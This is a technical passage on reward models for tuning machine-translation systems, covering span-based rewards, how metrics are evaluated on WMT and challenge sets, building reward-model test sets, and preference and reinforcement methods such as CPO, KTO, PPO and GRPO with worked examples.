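The other maps make this explanation less convincing. chrF was about 60 with all five, including the standard one, which hardly changed BLEU or COMET-22. French–English had a similar drop, while the English–German scores stayed level or improved. A difference in text formatting or chrF settings would explain this pattern more easily than a change in wording, though the paper doesn't confirm such a difference.

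An appendix to the journal version covers translations whose chrF fell while their xCOMET score rose. People rated these translations higher than the sentence-level system's versions. In one example, chrF fell from 63.4 to 59.7 while the human rating rose from 75 to 84. However, the translations come from the WMT 2024 English–German test, where average chrF had increased. Choosing cases where xCOMET improved also makes people more likely to see an improvement. The analysis shows that a better translation can have a lower chrF, but it doesn't explain the seven-point drop in French.

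### What human raters found

Two professional translators rated 200 items from the WMT 2018 English–German test on a scale from 0 to 100.

| NLLB version | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence-level rewards | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Word-level rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Word-level and sentence-level rewards both improved on supervised fine-tuning and were about equal to each other, with sentence-level rewards 0.7 points ahead when the two translators' scores are averaged. On the same test set, word-level rewards had led by 1.1 points on COMET-22 and had also led on the other neural metrics. Part of that lead may be specific to the metrics, several of which are closely related to the reward.

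A second study compared the two Tower versions on WMT 2024 texts, with 50 items from each of four length ranges. The version trained with word-level rewards averaged 82.6, 2.3 points higher than the version trained with sentence-level rewards, and the gap was larger for longer texts. This is consistent with the credit problem, since a single score is least informative when it covers many words. However, the two studies also used different systems and test sets, so length may not be the only reason their results differ.

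### Missing words

An omission leaves no wrong word to penalise. The leaflet translation "Take the tablets on an empty stomach" is dangerous because "not" is missing, but every word in it has a counterpart in the German. xCOMET labels only words in the translation. GemSpanEval can mark an omission in the source text, but that still leaves no token in the translation to penalise. In the 2020 study, annotators had no way to mark missing words or wrong word order, and they asked for one.

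With the standard map, an omission can go unpenalized. "Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator" omits the time limit, but if xCOMET marks nothing, it scores 0, the same as a complete translation. An empty output would also score 0. The 8–4–2–1 map happens to penalize omissions, which may be partly why it worked better. Dropping the seven words "and use it up within 14 days" lowers the total reward by 56. But the map counts words rather than content, so the system could drop "not" and recover the lost reward by adding "please".

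Sindhujan and colleagues' word tags offer a more precise solution. They mark untranslated text as an error on the token to the right of the gap, or on an extra end marker if the gap is at the end. In translation C, "refrigerator" would get the penalty for the missing article in "in refrigerator". Although the word itself is correct, penalizing it suits a system that writes from left to right, because the system should have written "the" after "in" but wrote "refrigerator" instead. Likewise, if a translation stops too early, the mistake is the end marker. Sindhujan and colleagues used these tags to help a model explain its quality scores, not as rewards for a translation system. Another option, which the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes, is to add word-level rewards to a sentence-level reward, which can reflect missing content.

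### When the predicted spans are wrong

Current span predictors make many mistakes. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations and compared their marks with those of several programs. Recall is the share of the errors marked by the linguists that a program also found. Precision is the share of a program's marks that matched one of the linguists' marks, and F1 combines the two measures.

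| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET, largest version | 18.3 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| One linguist against the others | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Best combination of language models | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 |

Some of xCOMET's apparent mistakes reflect disagreement among people, since even the linguists scored only 45.5 when compared with each other. But xCOMET scored far lower than the linguists and found only a third of the more serious errors. Guerreiro and colleagues measured character-level F1 on three language pairs, including English–Russian, and got similar averages of 0.27 for the version that Ramos and colleagues later used as a reward and 0.28 for the largest version. GPT-4, prompted in the style of AutoMQM, reached 0.26.

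xCOMET does much better on obvious errors in otherwise clean text. When Guerreiro and colleagues changed numbers in English translations, the smaller version failed to mark any error in 3.2% of cases for Chinese sources and 0.2% for Hebrew. For negation errors, the figures were 0.2% and 3.9%. In their published example of a negation error, however, the change adds a "not", which gives xCOMET a word to mark. Detecting a missing one may be harder.

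If xCOMET misses the error in "freezer", the 8–4–2–1 map gives that word 8 points, as many as "refrigerator". If it wrongly marks "refrigerator" as an error, it pushes the system towards another word, perhaps a worse one. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many candidates, which may be why a predictor this weak can still be useful. But if xCOMET overlooks the same kind of error every time, more training won't correct it.

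Labelling more words doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment on text summaries, *Text2Grad* (2025) compared rewards for selected spans with labels on about 70% of all tokens. The denser labels fell mostly on verbs and function words, and gave substantially worse results. *PAMT* divides the output into steps instead of using error spans, measures how much each step helps a fixed model predict the reference translation, and spreads that gain evenly over the step's tokens. This removes the need for an error detector but requires a reference for every training sentence.

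Better detectors exist. The best combination of language models tested by Popov and colleagues found 82% of the more serious errors, compared with 65% for a linguist. Three models list the errors separately and another merges the lists, at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. Like other scorers built on large language models, it may still be too expensive for tuning. Popov and colleagues tested it only as an evaluator, so its value as a reward is unknown.

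## Testing a reward model before training against it

Researchers often judge a metric by whether it ranks whole translation systems as people do. Tuning requires a metric that can rank individual translations, because each update compares a few candidates for the same source. Suppose one system's translations are on average 2 points better than another's on a 100-point scale, and a metric's score for any one translation has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging over 500 segments reduces the standard deviation of the error in the gap between the systems to about 0.95 points, so the metric ranks them correctly 98% of the time. It correctly ranks two translations of one source that differ by the same 2 points only 54% of the time.

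A metric can be better than another at ranking translation systems but worse at ranking individual translations. In the WMT 2022 results that Tan and Monz collected, PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, ordered 90.1% of system pairs correctly but only 50.8% of translation pairs. MetricX-XXL ordered 85.0% of system pairs and 58.8% of translation pairs correctly. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on system pairs would get the worse reward model.

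A metric can help compare systems even when it is useless as a reward. Gao and colleagues combine a few human scores with many automatic ones, and show that the share of human annotation this saves is roughly the squared correlation between human and metric score differences. A correlation of −0.6 therefore saves about 36% of the annotation, the same as a correlation of 0.6. But using the negatively correlated metric as a reward would push the system towards worse translations.

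### Accuracy on translations of one source

To judge how well a metric ranks translation systems, WMT has replaced pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs put in the right order, with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which also accounts for how certain each ranking is. For each pair, a significance test gives one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores, and the metric's SPA score is one minus the difference between them. If the human scores clearly separate two systems (p = 0.01) but the metric's scores barely do (p = 0.40), the metric gets 0.61 for that pair, even if it ranks the two systems correctly.

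Segment-level accuracy compares translations of the same source:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{C + T}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, and $T$ is the number that are tied in both the human and the metric scores. WMT calculates this accuracy for each source and then averages over sources. Neural metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so WMT counts score differences up to a threshold as ties, using the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

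Suppose the annotator of the refrigerator sentence overlooked both grammar errors in C. The penalties for A to D are then 1, 5, 5 and 25, so B and C tie. A hypothetical metric scores the four translations 0.90, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.86.

| Pair | Better according to people | Higher metric score | Correct without a threshold? | Correct with a threshold of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | A, by 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
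| A, C | A | A, by 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| A, D | A | A, by 0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| B, C | Tie | B, by 0.01 | No | Yes |
| B, D | B | D, by 0.03 | No | No |
| C, D | C | D, by 0.04 | No | No |

The accuracy is 50% without the threshold and 67% with it, which would be an excellent result in a WMT test. But the metric ranks D, the French translation, second. D's score is also slightly above the average of 0.8525, so a tuning method that subtracts the average would make French output more likely.

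Segment accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts every pair equally, however large the quality gap. *Hy-MT3* reports a different measure for WMT 2026, the correlation between metric and human score differences, which is more sensitive to large errors. This measure suits reward models better because the size of a reward difference affects the training update. For these four translations, the correlation is about 0.03, counting each difference in both directions.

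### Results from the WMT metrics tasks

In Tan and Monz's comparison on the WMT 2024 MQM data, which cover three language pairs, the 9-billion-parameter ReMedy had the highest segment accuracy, at 60.2%. MetricX-24 reached 58.5%, and both xCOMET and a GPT-4 prompt reached 57.6%. All four had an SPA between 85% and 87%. On the ESA data from the same year, ReMedy was slightly behind MetricX and xCOMET, mostly because of its results on English–Hindi and English–Icelandic.

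The WMT 2025 results, which Lavie and colleagues averaged over 14 language pairs with references, look quite different:

| Metric | Input besides the candidate | SPA | Segment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word vectors) | Reference | 79.1% | 55.8% |
| chrF | Reference | 78.9% | 55.4% |
| TASER (OpenAI's o3 with a prompt) | Source and reference | 84.6% | 54.9% |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 70.9% | 53.9% |
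| MetricX-25, reference-free | Source | 68.1% | 52.4% |
| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 57.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Source | 52.6% | 48.4% |

Sentinel-cand is a control that scores a translation without access to the source text. CometKiwi, which uses the source, was less accurate than this control both at ranking systems and on single segments. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but fell just below the control on single segments. Another control, Sentinel-src, uses only the source, so it gives every translation of that source the same score. It can be right only when people tied two translations, so its accuracy of 19.3% is the share of pairs that were tied.

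Lavie and colleagues can't fully explain why simple overlap metrics did so well. Switching from SPA back to ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the results, so the use of SPA probably isn't the reason. The organisers had chosen difficult sources, most of them paragraphs, and added languages that earlier campaigns did not cover. Trained metrics may be less accurate on such data. A good score on older WMT data is therefore weak evidence that a metric will be reliable for tuning on long texts or a new language pair.

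The 2026 results look better for small scorers. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists the findings paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This is encouraging for tuning, but CometKiwi's correlation was weak that year, so not every small model is competitive.

### What the averages hide

ACES, short for Translation Accuracy Challenge Set, tests one kind of error at a time. It covers 68 kinds in 146 language pairs, grouped into ten categories. Each example sets a good translation against one with a known error, and a metric should score the good one higher. The result for a category is the share of correct decisions minus the share of wrong ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. Tan and Monz's results include these:

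| Metric | Uses a reference? | Omission | Addition | Untranslated text | Wrong language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 3.71 |
| MetricX, 13 billion parameters | Yes | 0.53 | −0.10 | 0.65 | −0.32 | 13.54 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.54 | −0.32 | 16.41 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.36 | 16.95 |
| ReMedy, 9 billion parameters | Yes | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 19.90 |
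| The same ReMedy model | No | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 18.93 |

A value of −0.32 means that COMET-22 and MetricX chose correctly in only 34% of the wrong-language examples, which is worse than guessing. Tan and Monz find this unsurprising, because a translation into the wrong language can still have the right meaning. ReMedy's 0.31 means it chose correctly in 66%. Without a reference translation, its accuracy drops to 52%, so a developer could not rely on it to reject D.

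COMET-22's weakness on wrong-language output barely affects its overall score because that category has a weight of only 1. Five categories, including omission and addition, are weighted 5, and punctuation is weighted 0.1. Perfect detection of wrong-language output would add 1.32 points to COMET-22's total, out of a maximum of 29.1. chrF has a very low overall score but detects wrong-language output well, since a French sentence shares few character sequences with an English reference.

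This failure occurred at WMT 2025, where some systems wrote Serbian in Latin script when the task required Cyrillic, or standard Arabic when it required Egyptian, and still passed the automatic filter that selected systems for human evaluation. Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each metric could flag translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human annotator had an F1 score of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4, 49% for MetricX-25 and 42% for COMET-22. These figures overstate the metrics' performance, because the researchers chose each metric's cut-off after seeing the human ratings.

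The Arabic scores were higher, with MetricX-25 at 77%, but Sentinel-src scored 76% without access to the translations. A metric could do almost as well by flagging every Arabic translation as catastrophic, because so many of them were.

### Telling terrible output from poor output

WMT campaigns mostly compare good systems. The Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC) instead uses translations ranging from near-gibberish to medium quality, produced by models saved at different stages of their training. A metric should give higher scores to translations from later stages.

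Tan and Monz plotted each metric's scores by stage for English–German. ReMedy's scores separated the stages clearly, while those of xCOMET and MetricX overlapped more, especially for models with BLEU scores between 1 and 16. The plots show only score distributions, so they don't show how often each metric would correctly order two candidates for the same source.

A developer who starts from a strong system may never need a reward model that can tell poor translations from terrible ones. This ability matters more for languages with little training data, where most of a system's candidates may be poor and training can improve them only if the reward reflects that difference. It would also matter if tuning went wrong and the system began to write text that no WMT entrant would have submitted.

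### Two fields with separate tests

Gehrmann argues that researchers who build reward models for chat assistants are repeating work on metrics, including developing test sets. He analysed the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work on reward modelling. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI work that helped establish RLHF, included no evaluation of its reward model.

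Gehrmann's first experiment used RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark whose translation part tests whether a model can pick which of two translations people rated higher. Its developers had concluded that the hard examples needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann ran one, the 2022 version of CometKiwi, on those examples.

| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
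|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi, 550 million parameters | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi was the best for English to Chinese and nearly the best for English to German, but it did badly when translations were into English. It averaged 68% over the four directions, against 72% for GPT-4o. The experiment shows that the benchmark lacked an obvious baseline. It doesn't show that metrics are generally better, and it compared CometKiwi with two general language models, not with models trained specifically to give rewards.

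In the second experiment, language models judged whether the articles supported the claims in 7,793 summaries. Their judgements had a correlation of at most 0.50 with human judgements, compared with 0.59 for an older metric trained on judgements from the same collection. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two strong models can therefore make the same mistakes, which makes using one to check the other a weaker safeguard than it seems.

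Gehrmann accepts that the fields differ in some ways. A reward model for an assistant also has to score decisions about whether to refuse a request, which depend on the developer's policies. Translation involves fewer such decisions, so tests designed for metrics carry over more easily to translation reward models.

### Building a test set

Before tuning, a developer can damage correct translations in known ways and check the scores. The refrigerator sentence gives these examples:

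| Test | Candidate |
|---|---|
| Empty output | No text |
| Copied source | The German sentence unchanged |
| Wrong language | D, the French translation |
| Omitted clause | Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator. |
| Added sentence | Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator and use it up within 14 days. Shake well before use. |
| Changed number | Store the opened bottle in the refrigerator and use it up within 40 days. |
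| Repeated text | The correct translation twice |

Testing whether the reward model penalizes changed names requires other source sentences, ones that contain names. Translation systems built on language models may also add comments or refuse to translate, so the test set should include examples of both.

Each damaged version should score lower than the correct translation, and also lower than A, whose only error is "14 day" instead of "14 days". The comparison with A is harder and closer to tuning, where a bad candidate is often compared with a slightly flawed one. The set should also include harmless rewordings, so "finish it within 14 days" should score about the same as "use it up within 14 days".

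The size of the gap matters as well as the order. Suppose leaving out the clause lowers the reward by 0.01, while rewards for ordinary candidates for the same source vary by 0.05. The reward model passes the test, but a small change of style could raise the reward by more than the omission lowers it. The number of examples also limits how much a pass shows. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 wrong-language examples could still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

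The other half of the test set should come from the system the developer wants to tune, sampled with the same settings as in training. Eight candidates for each of 100 sources give 2,800 pairs. At the 34 seconds per segment that Kocmi and colleagues measured for ESA, rating the 800 translations would take about seven and a half hours. One person should rate all eight candidates for a source. The developer can use these ratings to measure segment accuracy and to check whether the candidate with the highest reward is better than the average one, which tests the reward model under mild optimisation without any training.

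### Predicting what happens during tuning

Some evidence suggests that more accurate metrics make better rewards. Tan and Monz used either xCOMET or ReMedy to rank three existing translations of each source, then trained ALMA-13B, a translation model, on the resulting preferences. On WMT 2022 texts in ten language pairs, ALMA scored 29.8 BLEU when trained on ReMedy's rankings and 28.6 when trained on xCOMET's. Even its xCOMET score was slightly higher with ReMedy's rankings, at 90.3 against 90.2. But the gains on neural metrics were all small, and no people compared the outputs. The three translations were also fixed in advance, so training could not reward ALMA for producing new kinds of text that ReMedy overrates.

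Lavie and colleagues found signs that metrics become less accurate once developers have tuned systems against them. They recalculated SPA after removing the WMT 2025 systems that might have used metrics in training. COMET-22 rose from 70.9% to 77.0% and the reference-free MetricX-25 from 68.1% to 74.7%, while chrF and GPT-4.1 changed by less than one point. Removing systems also changes how hard the rest are to rank, and the scores of a few weak language-model judges fell by as much as 9 points. But the scores of COMET and its relatives all rose, which would be odd if chance were the only cause. Testing these metrics only on untuned systems would have overestimated their accuracy on tuned ones.

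Even if a reward model does well on a test set and never changes, tuning against it can make bad translations more common. Suppose the untuned system produces a certain kind of bad translation once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model greatly overrates it. A test set of 1,000 random samples has a 37% chance of containing no example, and one example would barely affect the average accuracy. If each round of tuning multiplies the odds of such translations by 1.5, they will make up more than half of all output after 18 rounds.

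Picking the best of 64 candidates instead of eight would be a more thorough search for such cases, but it would still find only what the untuned system writes fairly often. Deliberately damaged translations cover some rarer failures, but only those the developer has thought of. Failing a test is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but passing is evidence only about the kinds of text tested, so the developer also needs to have people rate new samples at intervals during training.

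## Fine-tuning the translation system on preferences or rewards

Methods for using a reward model differ in optimisation pressure, an informal term for how hard a method pushes the reward up. Choosing among translations that the system has already written applies less pressure than having the system write new ones, scoring them and adjusting its parameters thousands of times. More pressure can bring larger gains, but it also gives any flaw in the reward model more chances to affect the translations. The methods below run roughly from less pressure to more.

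### Filtering data and choosing among candidates

Filtering applies the reward model to the training data. A QE model scores each source with its reference, and the developer keeps the best pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos et al., 2023) tested this with T5-Large. For English–German, the best 500,000 of 4.5 million pairs gave the best system, raising BLEU from 35.0 to 35.5. For English–French, the best 300,000 of more than 40 million pairs raised it from 31.5 to 35.6. Random subsets slightly lowered BLEU for both language pairs.

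Reranking happens when the system translates. In N-best reranking, the system writes $N$ candidates and a QE model picks the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric $u$ instead, with the candidates standing in for references:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u\big(y^{(j)}, y\big)$$

MBR decoding chooses the candidate that scores best on average when compared with the others. A single French candidate among 99 English ones would probably not be chosen, even if a QE model scored it too highly. MBR decoding needs $N^2$ scores for each source, while N-best reranking needs $N$.

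Ramos and colleagues compared both with reinforcement learning, starting from the system trained on filtered data and giving the rerankers 100 candidates per source. The English–German results include these:

| | BLEU | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on filtered data | 35.5 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on COMET-QE | 36.0 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
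| N-best reranking with COMET-QE | 31.5 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 33.6 | 88.0 | 47.9 | 76.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then MBR with COMET | 34.6 | 88.2 | 50.1 | 77.2 |

N-best reranking, which used COMET-QE to pick the best of 100 candidate translations, raised the COMET-QE score by 11.8 points, while BLEU fell by 4 and BLEURT didn't change. Reinforcement learning raised COMET-QE by 2.7 points. Reranking therefore optimized the reward more strongly than this training run did, but which method does so depends on their settings. Reranking has the advantage of leaving the translation system unchanged, so a developer who discovers a flaw in the reward model can turn reranking off.

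Reinforcement learning took 288 minutes, after which the system translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes. N-best reranking needed no training but took 183 minutes for the same sentences. At those speeds, reinforcement learning takes less total time if there are more than about 4,900 sentences to translate.

### Training on the best of several samples

The system can also learn from its own best translations. It generates $k$ translations of each source text, and supervised fine-tuning uses the one the reward model scores highest as the reference. This method needs source texts and a reward model but no human translations.

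Suppose the system writes A, B, C and D from the refrigerator example with equal probability, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The best of four samples is then A in 68% of cases, B in 25%, C in 6% and D in 0.4%. If fine-tuning reproduced these proportions, the best of four in a second round would be A 99% of the time. A reward model that wrongly ranked D first would make D dominate just as quickly. RAFT, a method of this kind, collapsed in the translation experiments of *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) until a change to the reward fixed the problem.

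### Staying close to the starting system

Most of the stronger methods subtract a penalty when the system moves away from its starting point. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, explains, training keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, which computes its own probability for each sampled text. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

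Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, called the "reference model" (unrelated to reference translations), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the tuned model assigns more probability to texts that are unlikely under the frozen copy.

If training could reach any distribution, the best one would be

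$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each translation's starting probability gets multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Take A to D with equal starting probabilities and their MQM penalties as negative rewards, −1, −5, −7 and −25. With $\beta = 5$, the best probabilities are 57%, 26%, 17% and 0.5%. With $\beta = 1$, A gets 98%.

The same formula gives the effect of a reward error. If the reward model overrates one translation by 5 points, its odds against the others are 2.7 times too high with $\beta = 5$ and 148 times too high with $\beta = 1$. The penalty limits this effect, but it restricts good changes as much as bad ones.

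### Learning from pairs with DPO and CPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) aims for the same optimum without a separate reward model and without sampling. Solving the formula for $p^*$ gives $r = \beta \log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the source. In the Bradley–Terry loss this term cancels, because both translations in a pair have the same source. Putting the tuned system in place of $p^*$ leaves

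$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training on the pair A and C raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of C by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47. It would also fall to 0.47 if A's log-probability dropped by 1 and C's by 6, although the system would then write A only 37% as often as before. The loss falls as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, even if both translations become less likely.

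*Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) gives the usual reason for training on pairs, that a single reference can't show small differences in quality. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) adds that the reference may not be the best translation available. On a set of high-quality human translations into English, the largest CometKiwi model scored ALMA-13B's output higher than the reference 73% of the time.

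Their method, CPO, changes DPO in two ways. It drops the frozen copy, which roughly halves memory use and computing time, and it adds the ordinary supervised loss on the better translation:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The second term prevents both probabilities from falling together. Xu and colleagues justify dropping the frozen copy with a proof that the first term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss. But the proof assumes a reference model that already produces the preferred translations perfectly. DPO normally uses the starting system as its reference, so the proof doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO as people use it. In CPO, only the supervised term and the short training keep the system close to its starting point.

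Training took about 22,000 sentence pairs in ten translation directions. For most sources there were three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. Two reference-free metrics scored them, and the highest and lowest became the pair. A single pass over the data updated 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. These are the resulting scores from the largest CometKiwi:

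| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B before tuning | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| Supervised training on the better translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

The supervised term probably explains much of CPO's lead over DPO, since adding it to DPO also brought significant gains.

The same CometKiwi model had helped to choose the pairs. Xu and colleagues argue that the gain can't come only from favouring that metric, because supervised training and DPO used the same pairs and sometimes lowered the score. This argument is weak, because one method's failure to raise a metric doesn't show why another method succeeds. Their human evaluation is better evidence. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese–English sentences from 0 to 6, without knowing which system had produced which version. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 after tuning, and the tuned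 version won 37.5% of the comparisons, lost 22.2% and tied the rest.

The worse translation in a pair needs to be plausible. When the team instead made it by deleting and swapping words in the better one, the CometKiwi score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. A system that already writes fluent sentences learns little from rejecting scrambled ones. By the same logic, the pair of A and B, which differ by "freezer" and a missing "s", should teach a good system more than the pair of A and D.

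The choice of ranker also matters somewhat. When Tan and Monz used ReMedy instead of xCOMET to rank the three translations, BLEU rose by 1.2 points on WMT 2022 but COMET-22 rose by only 0.3, and results on WMT 2023 were similar. ReMedy may have ranked the human reference first more often than xCOMET did, which would by itself increase word overlap with other references. CPO is still used, for example as the basis of the training objective in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*.

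### Learning from accept-or-reject labels with KTO

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on each labelled translation separately, so it can also use source texts whose translations all passed or all failed. It is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

KTO starts from the same log-ratio as DPO, $\ell = \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely the system has become to write this translation. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss:

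$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big) & \text{if accepted} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))\big) & \text{if rejected} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, estimated from each training batch. An accepted translation's loss falls below half of $\lambda_D$ only when its log-ratio exceeds $z_0$. With both weights at 1, every translation starts with a loss of 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $z_0$ has reached 1, an accepted A with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of 0.48, and a rejected C with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.40. If annotators accept far more translations than they reject, a larger $\lambda_U$ can compensate for the smaller number of rejections.

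The loss is steepest where $\ell$ equals $z_0$ and flattens on both sides, so a label that strongly contradicts what the system has learned has little influence. In DPO, such a label has nearly its maximum influence. This makes KTO more tolerant of mistaken labels but slower to correct a mistake that the system has learned well. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) therefore recommends KTO when the rejected outputs are noisy, scarce or only partly paired.

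Post-editing data fit this description, since translations that editors leave unchanged form no pairs. KTO could use these translations as accepted examples. It still couldn't train the system to prefer A to B under the lenient limit of 5 penalty points, because both pass.

In experiments on general language models, *KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of methods that use pairs. It also concludes that no single loss is best everywhere, so the comparison remains open for translation.

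### REINFORCE and PPO

DPO, CPO and KTO usually train on a fixed set of translations. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the current system, so the reward model also scores the new kinds of text that tuning produces. The oldest method, REINFORCE, follows from one line of calculus. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

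Training samples a translation, computes the parameter change that would make it more probable, and scales that change by the reward. When MQM penalties serve as negative rewards, each update lowers the probability of the sampled translation, even if it is the best one. The best translation becomes more probable only because updates on the others lower their probability more. The updates are correct when averaged over many samples, but a few samples can be badly misleading.

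Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. Probabilities sum to 1, so $\nabla \log p$ averages to zero, and subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With the average of −9.5 as the baseline, A's reward of −1 becomes an advantage of +8.5.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the words written so far, and uses the prediction as a baseline for each token. The value model is often as large as the translation system, which makes four models in all, with the reward model and the frozen copy. PPO's clipping is part of its objective. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the one at the time of sampling, and $A$ the advantage, PPO maximises

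$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$, often set to 0.2, limits the size of each change. PPO computes an advantage for every token, so it suits word-level rewards, and Ramos and colleagues used it for theirs.

### GRPO on four translations

GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value model. Instead, the system writes a group of $G$ candidates for each source, and the group supplies the baseline:

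$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*Mending the Holes* gives the full objective for translation, which averages the clipped term over the group and subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

The rewards for A to D are −1, −5, −7 and −25, with a mean of −9.5 and a standard deviation of 9.2. The next table gives the advantages and two variations.

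| | Reward | Advantage | If D's reward were −8 | If D were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 1.34 |
| B | −5 | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| C | −7 | 0.27 | −0.65 | −1.07 |
| D | −25 | −1.68 | −1.03 | |

D's reward pulls the average down so far that C becomes more probable, as with the rescaled penalties earlier. If D's reward were −8, C's advantage would be about −0.65, though B's would still be slightly positive.

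Dividing by the standard deviation also loses information. D's extreme reward shrinks the gap between A and C to 0.65, compared with 2.24 when D gets −8, so one disastrous candidate obscures most of the information about the others. The effect should fade as D becomes rare, since C and B both fall below the average once D no longer appears. But a system that still produces an occasional disastrous translation would keep learning slowly from its ordinary mistakes.

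A group with four equal scores gives no training signal, and nearly equal scores can be worse. Rewards of 0.950, 0.950, 0.950 and 0.951 give the last candidate an advantage of 1.73, almost twice A's advantage in the main example. A difference of one thousandth is probably noise in the reward model, but GRPO still strongly reinforces the last candidate.

Supervised fine-tuning makes equal scores more likely, because it concentrates the system on a few similar translations. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports this problem in a system for 1,600 languages. After supervised training, the gradients under standard GRPO nearly vanished, so the team switched to a variant called DAPO and added back a KL penalty. Half of the final reward came from MetricX and half from character and word overlap with references. Training on narrow, templated instructions improved results on similar inputs but generalised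 poorly.

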